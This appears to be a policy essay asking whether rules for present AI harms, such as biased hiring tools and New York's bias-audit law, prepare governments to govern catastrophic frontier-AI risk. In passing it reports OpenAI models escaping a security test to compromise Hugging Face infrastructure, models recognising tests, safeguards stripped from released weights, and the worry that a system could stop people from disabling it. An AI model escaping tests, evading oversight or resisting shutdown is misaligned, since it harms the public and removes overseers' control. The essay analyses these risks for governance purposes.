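# Regulating present AI harms as a stepping stone to governing catastrophic risk

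## What is the stepping-stone argument about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does harm. Hiring software discriminates, chatbots mislead or injure their users, and companies gather personal data without consent. American state legislators have responded, introducing more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacting almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Many researchers also worry about catastrophic risk, which is the risk that AI will cause mass casualties or very large economic damage, or that humans will lose control of it. They worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks.

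The stepping-stone argument is that regulating present harms builds capacity that governments can later use against catastrophic risk. A government that regulates hiring software, for example, ends up with a law it can amend, officials who understand AI, and companies used to answering regulators' questions. The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) defend this view in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

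The lock-in objection is that rules written for present harms entrench a framework poorly suited to general-purpose, fast-improving models. Once companies, lawyers and regulators have organised their work around a list of regulated uses, they have reasons to keep the list, and dangers that don't come from a listed use get little attention.

### How an AI system comes into being

To build a chatbot, a developer gathers and cleans a huge number of examples from across the internet, then trains a model on them for weeks or months using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls the result a base model. Developers then refine it, for instance by rewarding the answers they want and penalising those they do not.

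Some present harms start this early. Curl and Rozenshtein recount how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, built its database by scraping billions of images from Facebook and other platforms, and how a lawsuit over the practice ended in a $50 million settlement. Prejudice in the data can also pass into the model. Models acquire dangerous abilities and tendencies during training as well. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that if a model develops a tendency to deceive people, it will probably do so in training, and that its eventual users will have little ability to detect the problem.

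Developers test a model throughout development, often alternating tests with more training. Tests meant to catch harm can also cause it. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Tests can also miss problems, because models have become more likely to tell a test from real use.

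Next, the company uses the model itself, a stage that outsiders rarely see. The most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the practice. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with consumer products such as cars and toys, for which crash tests and choking tests make sense because the main risk is to the customer. Unlike a car that never leaves the factory, a model that never leaves the laboratory might endanger the public, for example if it helps to run the company's own security and undermines it.

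A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and let customers use it over the internet, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove safeguards from them more easily. Either way, people outside the company can then use the model for fraud, fake images or cyberattacks.

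Finally, developers and their customers build the model into products. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Another company might use GPT-5 to answer customers' complaints or rank job applicants. Most of the familiar present harms reach people at this stage. In practice the stages overlap. AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own towards a goal, blur them further because tests before release are a poor guide to what an agent will do in operation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this point about standards that assume separate stages. The order still matters for law, because a rule that applies only when somebody uses a finished product doesn't cover training or internal use.

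### A biased hiring tool and a model that can attack networks

The best-known case of a present harm in hiring is an experimental program that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. The program marked women down, having learned to penalise résumés that contained the word "women's", as Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. Amazon noticed the bias in 2015 and edited the program to treat such terms as neutral, but abandoned it by early 2017 because the company could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*.

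Current models do not typically reject women more often, however. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave language models thousands of real American job postings with pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a telephone interview. Of the thirteen models they tested for gender bias, only the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, significantly favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the others favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) raises the possibility that the direction also depends on how an employer words the job description. The bias is real, but a law based on the assumption that it always runs in one direction would be out of date.

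The catastrophic example is easier to follow with some background on what frontier models can do at the end of 2026. A year earlier they could already write working software and answer doctoral-level science questions as well as experts. Their progress since then is especially well documented in cyberattack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, built as a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. That network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2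 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, though the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. However, the testing company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that, on a set of challenges using real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard ones and none in the top, "elite" class.

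A biased tool hurts applicants one at a time, while a serious cyberattack would hurt a bank's customers or a hospital's patients, most of whom had no dealings with the model or its developer. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, gives a sense of the scale lawmakers have in mind. It defined "critical harms" as certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

They also differ in how often they occur. Hiring decisions happen constantly, and each adds a little evidence. With a gap of 1.92 percentage points, about 19 more men than women would get an interview out of every thousand matched pairs. No single rejected woman could detect that gap, but Gao and colleagues had enough data to do so, with 48,048 gender pairs for each model. A catastrophic attack may happen once or never, so a regulator has no rate to measure and must rely on tests of what a model could do.

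Harm in hiring is easier to reverse, though not completely. Amazon could drop its program, and a court can order compensation, but an applicant can't recover the years she would have spent in the job. Stolen data and publicly released model weights can't be taken back.

Hiring offers many past cases to study. Economists have been sending employers fictitious résumés to measure discrimination for more than twenty years, and courts are now hearing claims about hiring software. In June 2026 a federal judge let a proposed class action go ahead against Workday, whose programs screen applicants for many employers, over alleged discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40. The plaintiffs must still prove these allegations, according to The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*, and Workday calls them false. The record on AI-assisted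 cyberattacks is more limited. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September 2026, but none of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited were new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. A regulator can learn from those incidents about faster versions of familiar attacks, but less about a model that finds its own way into a well-defended network.

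### Regulating the use, the model or the company

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that runs on a frontier model. A student uses it to write poems, a bank uses it to sort job applications, and someone else asks it how to break into a power company's network. Which legal duties apply depends on what triggers them.

Use-based regulation ties duties to what people do with a system. The poems would bring no duties, but the job applications would. Under House Bill 1709, which Texan legislators considered until March 2025, developers, distributors and business users would all have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to employment, banking or similar opportunities. An assessment of the bank's hiring would not have needed to cover the chatbot's skill at breaking into networks. There is still a respectable case for this approach,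 since the harm from a hiring tool depends heavily on who relies on it and for what. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that rules follow uses and their impact, and that lawmakers use technical proxies sparingly.

Model-based regulation is based on properties of the model instead. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations to train and, after an amendment, at least $100 million in computing costs. If the chatbot's model crossed those thresholds, its developer would have had to submit a plan for testing and reducing the risk of critical harms, and take reasonable care to avoid them, however customers used the chatbot. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, training compute appeals to regulators because it tracks ability fairly well,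 is easy to measure and spares smaller developers. But it can be a misleading measure of ability. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell outside the bill.

They prefer entity-based regulation, which ties duties to the company. As an example, they suggest covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer above that threshold would be responsible for how it trains, tests, guards and uses all its models, including any it never releases. The duties could also cover matters unrelated to a model's properties, such as vetting new staff or protecting an important algorithm from foreign spies. The law would not apply to a start-up below the threshold, even if it offered the same chatbot as a company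 above it. Lawmakers can also mix these approaches, for example by using a model's training compute to decide whether the law covers a company, and then regulating everything risky that the company does.

### What a public body needs in order to act

These rules have little effect unless someone can enforce them. Enforcement depends on institutional capacity, which means the legal powers, information, expertise, enforcement record and political support that let a public body act.

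Legal powers let a regulator demand documents, inspect, impose fines or stop a product. SB 1047, for instance, would have let the state's attorney general seek damages for critical harms caused by a breach of the bill's duties. The regulator also needs information to decide where to use such powers. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents already has an entry on the Workday dispute, *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026), while outsiders know little about the models that developers use only internally.

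The expertise an agency needs is specific to the task. To audit a hiring tool, it needs people who know statistics and employment law. To judge whether a model can attack a network, it needs people who can build a realistic network and follow what the model did inside it. An enforcement record consists of past cases, which show companies what to expect and settle what a law covers. The Workday case, though brought by job applicants rather than an agency, may help settle when the maker of screening software, and not just the employer, is liable for discrimination. Political support keeps an agency's money and powers in place when those it regulates object. Without enough support, a bill can pass the legislature and still be vetoed by the governor, as SB 1047 was.

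A public body can have some of these parts and lack others. AISI has expertise in cyberattacks, but it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models as voluntary collaborations. Carry-over, the use of capacity built for one kind of harm against another, can also be limited to some of the parts.

Both claims can therefore be true of a single law. Suppose an act on AI in hiring lets an agency demand records from any company that develops AI, funds engineers to read them, and requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of every tool that ranks applicants. If a frontier model later broke into a real network, the agency could immediately demand the developer's records, much as the stepping-stone claim predicts. The audits would be of no use, because they measure gaps between groups of applicants. They could even get in the way of reform, because auditors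 would depend on them for income and employers would have arranged their procedures around them, and both might resist a new law that focused on the model or its developer. But if the act let the agency demand records only from employers, as a law about hiring easily might, the agency would still have its engineers but no right to see the developer's files.

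## Why might rules for today's harms prepare governments for catastrophe?

The stepping-stone argument grew out of an attempt to end a dispute between researchers. In the mid-2010s, one group wanted to focus on the harms of existing AI and the other on the far more capable systems that might follow, and each tended to see the other as a distraction. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that much of the same work would serve both. He expected near-term AI policy to create "processes and competencies" that would be useful for long-term AI. Legal scholars were already learning technical details to write about robots and driverless cars, and new policy would create a demand for people with AI backgrounds inside government. Baum also recognized that far higher pay in industry would make it difficult for government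 to attract them.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, likewise argued that the policies and collaborations being developed at the time on problems such as privacy and bias could significantly affect long-term outcomes. Governments had hardly any AI rules then, so nobody could yet check this prediction.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reason

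In 2021 Stix and Maas asked how the two groups could cooperate without settling their dispute. They borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy but disagree about why it is right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. They suggest that in AI, both groups could support rules on publishing research that others might misuse. Some would support the rules out of concern about criminals and the abuse of vulnerable people, and others out of concern about what happens when anyone can build a very advanced system.

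Stix and Maas also looked at how earlier groups of experts fared. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped prepare the ground for the treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public argument in 2003 and may have lost influence as a result. These cases suggest that experts do better when they are united, but they don't show whether a rule made for one harm helps with another. Stix and Maas accept that present rules will not always transfer to future problems, and call such rules "second-best tools" that are often preferable to waiting for slow new legislation.

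They concede several limits. An incompletely theorized agreement may be brittle, because people who never examined why they agreed can't tell which later question will divide them. It is also a stopgap, and if the groups adopt a policy too early, they may never have the conversation that would have led both to a different one. The case for setting the dispute aside assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the dispute won't be resolved soon, and some people would deny both. Finally, the groups might agree only on a vague principle such as "responsible AI", which would hide their differences without regulating anything.

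Brittleness seems the most serious of these for the stepping-stone claim. Suppose both groups support mandatory testing, but for different reasons. When legislators have to decide which systems to test, those reasons will lead one group to choose tools that make decisions about people and the other to choose models that could break into networks.

### Amending, prescreening and building a coalition

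The essay by Tokson and colleagues is a short version of *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article by the same three professors (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024). By "systemic" they mean regulation of the technology itself, from design and training through to deployment. They also support some laws on particular uses. But when an IBM representative urged Congress to regulate only applications, such as credit decisions and the screening of job applicants, they called the approach "myopic". Most of the mechanisms they describe need a law that reaches the technology itself, so their claim applies only partly to laws on particular uses.

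The professors first argue that once an AI law is in place, lawmakers can respond to a new threat by amending it instead of writing a new one. This is plausible, since the first law will already have definitions, an agency and some procedures. Speed matters because the best models improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. But whether amending is easier is an empirical question, and the professors give no example. An amendment needs a majority in the same legislature as a new bill, and by then the regulated companies know what they stand to lose.

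Illinois offers a little evidence against this step. The state already had a law on AI in video job interviews, but its legislators passed a separate act to address catastrophic risk. That act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has provisions that mirror laws in California and New York, according to NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen*. Legislators apparently found it easier to borrow from other states' frontier laws than to extend their own interview law. They may still have learned something about AI from the interview law, but that would be a different benefit from the one the professors describe.

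A law that requires the government to screen AI models for present harms before release also gives officials a better chance of spotting a dangerous one. Arbel and colleagues go further and propose licensing. A company would need approval before developing a new system or applying one in a new context, and might have to justify its safety, accuracy and freedom from discrimination. They want oversight to begin during development because errors can occur there. In one OpenAI training run, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what human raters had scored lowest, which was sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Nobody was harmed, and a check before release would have caught the fault, but a similar mistake would be more worrying in a model that could do damage during training, before its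 developers noticed.

The professors also expect lawsuits over present harms to expose malfunctioning systems before they cause widespread damage. Evidence could test this prediction too, which holds only if the faults that injure plaintiffs today are related to those that would cause a disaster.

Their political argument is that "a political culture that recognizes AI risk in one area" will more readily recognise it in another. They compare this to climate change, citing research in which people who had experienced or recognised its immediate effects were more likely to change their opinion of the problem as a whole. The comparison is not close, because a heatwave has the same cause as long-term warming and so gives people a sample of it, while a biased hiring tool does not obviously give them a sample of an attack on a power company.

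Experiments on public opinion give some indirect support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Hoes and Gilardi's finding that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about current harms. This is evidence against the idea that the two concerns compete in people's minds. It doesn't show whether acting on present harms builds support for acting on catastrophic ones, or whether the two compete for space in institutions' budgets and agendas.

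The coalition barely exists among researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far papers engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. They also found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. I don't think these figures refute the political claim, because a technical paper on fairness has little reason to discuss rogue AI, and people can back the same bill without writing papers together.

 

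### Measures that both camps could support

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, are more specific about what a coalition should ask for. Their worry is that technology companies will defeat regulation of every kind while its supporters argue with one another. They propose six measures:

- **Public expertise.** Governments would raise salaries, fund agencies properly and hire faster.
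- **Measurement science.** Researchers would develop standard, repeatable tests, so that companies could no longer pick out a few flattering results.
- **Third-party audits.** Federal agencies could buy only AI systems that an independent auditor had certified, and a public body could oversee the auditors, as one already does for the auditors of listed companies.
- **Incident tracking.** A public system would record AI failures, with government money and powers of investigation behind it.
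- **Disclosure.** Developers of high-stakes systems would share information on training data, internal tests and risk management.
- **Liability.** Developers of unreasonably dangerous AI would pay for the damage it causes.

Of these measures, expertise is the least tied to any one harm. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators who understand the technology can respond when new abilities or companies appear, though a more capable regulator can also abuse its position. How much the other measures help with catastrophic risks depends more on their design. For instance, an incident reporting system might record only injuries to customers, and a disclosure rule might cover only finished products.

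The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, starts from a concern with catastrophe. Its *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorses three proposals that others had made to address present harms. Two come from the AI Now Institute. The first is that original developers should be liable for harm and unable to use a disclaimer to escape liability. The second is that regulators should scrutinise general-purpose models throughout the product cycle, including the choice of training data. The third proposal, from the European Union's draft AI Act, is that a human should be able to override a high-risk system.

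Scrutiny throughout the product cycle is close to what Arbel and colleagues want, and it could plausibly help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. Human oversight is harder to extend to catastrophic risks. A bank employee can overrule a recommendation to reject a loan, but an AI agent may take thousands of actions in the time a person needs to review a few. The Center hopes that people could detect and disable a hazardous system before it does harm. This assumes that they would notice the hazard in time and that the system could not stop them.

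### Four conditions for carry-over

Suppose officials screen a chatbot for bias, and its underlying model can also attack computer networks. The screening will help prevent an attack only if the officials examine the model itself, do so early enough, look for rare but dangerous behaviour, and can stop the company if they find it.

**Object.** A rule may apply to a model or to a product built on it. An auditor who tests a bank's hiring software sees the model perform one narrow task, usually with instructions and filters that the bank or its supplier has added. Most American state legislation on AI does not regulate how developers build their systems, according to Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*. Much existing state law therefore probably fails this condition.

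Rules that take effect when a model is released come too late to prevent earlier harm, such as the incident that LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Regulators can detect discrimination from average rates, but only a model's worst behaviour is relevant to catastrophic risk. They need different ways of making decisions with these two kinds of evidence. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends "maximin", or choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

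Suppose, for example, that a regulator can let a company release a model now or make it wait for more tests. If the model is safe, society gains 10 from release and 6 from waiting. If it is dangerous, society loses 1,000 from release and 5 from waiting. Release has the better average result if the chance of danger is below about 0.4%, but nobody knows whether it is that low. A regulator using maximin doesn't need to know. It compares only the worst results, a loss of 1,000 from release and 5 from waiting, and so makes the company wait.

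Maximin would forbid many useful things if it were applied everywhere, and its supporters reserve it for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. An agency that has spent years on hiring cases may have neither the legal authority to reason this way nor the habit of doing so. If its statute requires proof of a disparity between groups, it has no grounds to act on one alarming test result.

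Somebody must have the power to halt the training, release or use of a model. A regulator with authority only over employers can make a bank stop using its hiring software, but it can't stop the developer from selling the same model to others. Such power is uncommon even in law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed have relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment.

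The four conditions apply to rules more than to people. An engineer who learned to test models for employment discrimination at a government agency can use some of that skill in a new job, even if the rule behind the testing met none of them. A rule that fails one condition may still be worth having if legislators can fix it later, but this again relies on the unproven claim that rules are easy to amend.

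### Does red teaming meet the conditions?

Tokson and colleagues' best example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A law might require red teaming to prevent toxic outputs. The researchers argue that the same procedures also help reveal how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains.

How much red-teaming for today's harms helps prepare for catastrophe depends partly on what the testers are given. Testers with the underlying model can learn something about every product built on it, whereas those with only the finished chatbot may get it to produce an insult, which the company may then filter out without changing the model. Even findings about the model may no longer hold once the developer publishes its weights. Arbel and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers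 spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model. The modified model gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus, which the original had refused to do. A red team that tested only the original would have missed this risk, even though anyone with a modest budget could make the modified version.

Red teaming can happen at any time, including during training. But a law against toxic outputs would naturally require it before public release, because the outputs can't offend the public until then. A company could then use a model internally for months before the duty applied. To meet the condition, legislators would have to decide when testing must happen with some other danger in mind.

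Red teaming does best on evidence. Testers look for the worst behaviour they can produce, not the average, and a single success proves that the behaviour is possible. This prepares governments for catastrophic risk better than comparing interview rates does. However, finding nothing proves much less, particularly when models can sometimes recognise a test. Arnold and Toner add that red teaming is ad hoc and doesn't produce reproducible metrics, so a regulator can't easily compare two models or say how much danger is too much.

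Red teaming does not by itself give regulators the power to stop a developer. Under the licensing system that Arbel and colleagues propose, an official could refuse approval after a bad result. But if the law only requires a developer to run the test and keep a record, the developer decides what to do next.

So the example partly supports the argument. The method of searching for bad behaviour carries over to catastrophic risks, and using it could give a government experienced testers. But the statute has to provide for access to the model, testing before internal use and the power to refuse approval, and a legislature concerned only with toxic outputs would have little reason to include them.

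### Kolt's objection

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) challenges this idea most directly. It argues that American and European proposals concentrated on immediate, familiar harms and neglected rare ones that could affect a whole society. A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt finds gaps in how the proposals addressed general-purpose models, proliferation and misuse, and gradual damage to political and social institutions. To illustrate misuse, he cites drug-discovery software that researchers adapted to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. A regulator checking the safety of a medicine would have had no reason to examine what else the software could design.

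Kolt traces the problem in Europe's draft AI Act, some of which legislators changed after he criticised it, to its basis in product safety, which is mainly concerned with injury to individual consumers. For example, if an AI tool writes computer code with security flaws, the programmer who uses it suffers a little, but the people who rely on the finished software suffer most and may never have heard of the tool. They will struggle to trace the harm to the tool's developer, and if the software is widely used, the damage may be more than any single company or insurer can pay for. This is a problem for liability, which both Arnold and Toner and the Center for AI Safety favour, because liability encourages a company to take care only up to the amount it expects to pay.

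Arbel and colleagues would answer that a legislature can pass laws on both discrimination and catastrophic risk, and that neither need impede the other. But legislatures have limited time, so work on one could delay the other. Another answer is that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways they might worsen other existential risks, but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Such an effect would be a reason to reduce present harms, but not evidence that doing so builds the capacity to govern catastrophic risks.

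A better reply uses Kolt's own remedies. He wants regulators to measure what advanced models can do, or require developers to audit them and report the results. He also wants regulators to protect employees who disclose dangers and to revise their rules as they learn, which he notes is routine in medicines and aviation. A government could begin all of this in response to present harms. If legislators worried about fraud set up an office to measure what models can do, that office might be the first to discover that a model can cause much greater harm.

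This seems to me a good reply, but it succeeds by changing the kind of rule under discussion.

A law that gives officials information about models can meet Kolt's objection, unlike one that covers only hiring software. Kolt also cites David Collingridge's dilemma: early on, nobody can foresee what a technology will do, and by the time they can, it has become expensive and difficult to control. Supporters of the stepping-stone approach have to believe that an early law will remain easy enough to change.

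Anyone can check a law's object, moment and power by reading the statute. The remaining steps depend on how people behave: whether legislators do amend early laws, whether concern spreads from one harm to another, and whether officials looking for bias would notice anything else. Kolt proposes testing a scheme that pays people for finding faults by having regulators deliberately insert vulnerabilities into high-risk systems and see whether anyone catches them. A government could test the prescreening claim similarly, by giving its bias reviewers a model with a planted dangerous ability and counting how many report it.

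## Do audits designed for bias carry over to frontier models?

An audit is an examination by an outsider with no stake in the result. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and lawmakers have more recently turned to audits of frontier models, so there is now a record to check the stepping-stone claim against. Anthropic made a version of that claim in 2024, arguing that outside testing of existing systems would also provide "infrastructure we can use for the systems of the future". *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the passage.

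### Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies from screening people with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

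The test is based on the impact ratio. To calculate it, the auditor divides each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool passes on to the next stage, by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and a hiring tool passes 60 women (30%) and 100 men (50%). The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. American employment regulators use a "four-fifths" rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look. If a tool scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

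A ratio of 0.6 doesn't break Local Law 144. The employer must publish the figure but may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale.

The ratio is also unstable for small groups. In a worked example in the city's rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an auditor could exclude these women. Excluding them avoids a noisy figure, but it also means nobody checks how the tool treats them.

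The definition of a covered tool is probably the most consequential part of the rules. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether its use is covered.

### What two evaluations found

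In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%).

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was outside the definition, or might have posted the report somewhere hard to find. It might also have seen a bad result and chosen not to publish it. Outsiders can't tell how many of these employers were required to post an audit, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

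Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that New York's hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a good reason to withhold its audit. Wright and colleagues estimate the fines for withholding an audit at no more than $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, had better access. In an audit published in December 2025, his staff examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that it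 had missed. Although these were only potential violations, so large a gap is hard to explain by differences of judgement.

The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of these went wrong, according to Employsome, a business website. This was a serious fault because the department relied on complaints to find violations. Even with a perfect helpline, the department would have missed many cases, because applicants can't complain about an AI tool if they don't know it is screening them. They often don't know, according to the Comptroller's own statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

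The law failed mainly because employers decided whether it applied to them and the city rarely checked. Neither evaluation attributes the failure to how the impact ratio is calculated. A law on frontier models could have the same weaknesses in coverage and enforcement even if it didn't use an impact ratio.

### What a frontier audit has to find

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of what an audit of a frontier developer should involve in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outsiders to use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

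The first task is to find the worst a model can do when skilled people try to misuse it. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in 3 of every 1,000 attempts. A difference of 0.3 percentage points would barely register in a hiring audit, but an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.95. A tester who knows how to prompt the model or give it better tools may also find a much higher success rate than an amateur would.

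Auditors also have to test the safeguards. They need access to two versions of the model. Testing it with its filters switched off shows how much harm it could do if they failed, and testing the ordinary version shows whether the filters work.

Finally, auditors have to look at the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one system can still misjudge the developer's overall risk. The company may use a riskier model internally, or change a filter the week after the audit. It may also protect its public service well but its model weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. This focus on the company resembles the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan, two of the paper's 48 authors, prefer.

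All this requires much more access than a bias audit does. In the city's worked example, the software vendor gives the auditor records of past applicants, and the auditor calculates ratios from them without running the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm. Wright and colleagues explain that, in practice, neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's code or training data.

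Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for frontier models. The levels differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The table compares the first three with a bias audit.

| Audit | Queries to the system | Internals | Documents | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | None needed | None | Applicants' results by sex and race, or test data | None needed |
| Level 1 (weeks to a few months) | Several versions, with filters on or off | Very little | A limited set about the audited system | Key staff, about governance |
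| Level 2 (months) | Same, with every safeguard removable | Partial | Safety arguments, decision records, sample logs, past incidents | Safety, security, policy and product staff |
| Level 3 (years) | Continuous monitoring | Full | Anything relevant | Anyone relevant |

At level 1 an auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but mostly takes the company's word for everything else. At level 2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and can catch careless work or selective reporting of favorable results. At level 3 the auditor could expose most concealment. Level 4 is for companies that might be actively lying, and would involve hardware inspections and unannounced visits. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible. They very roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more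 at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels.

### How much outsiders get to see

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had roughly the same access as an ordinary customer, who can send a model questions and read its answers. Developers chose who got more access and granted it under private contracts. Brundage and colleagues count only a few assessments as reaching level 1. In one of them, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

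METR has since investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that OpenAI gave METR the computing credits used in the investigation, worth about $400,000. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. It is encouraging that an outsider could investigate a real incident. But METR depended on the company under investigation for its most expensive input, and a closely related model might share the blind spots it was supposed to help find.

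In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a law that would make access more dependable. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, the law would require developers to let an independent evaluator use their most capable models, read unredacted risk reports and ask the developers questions. The evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk. This access would still fall short of level 3, but it would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill.

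### Did methods, auditors or rules pass across?

Few methods carried over from bias audits to frontier models. Brundage and colleagues take their main lessons from financial auditing, aviation and other safety-critical engineering, the testing of food and consumer products, and penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its computers. They mention earlier work on auditing algorithms mostly in a footnote, as one of the things their proposal builds on. The wider literature has a weak link to New York, in that *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) cites the study by Wright and colleagues. The impact ratio is not part of the four levels, and it is hard to see how it would be useful there.

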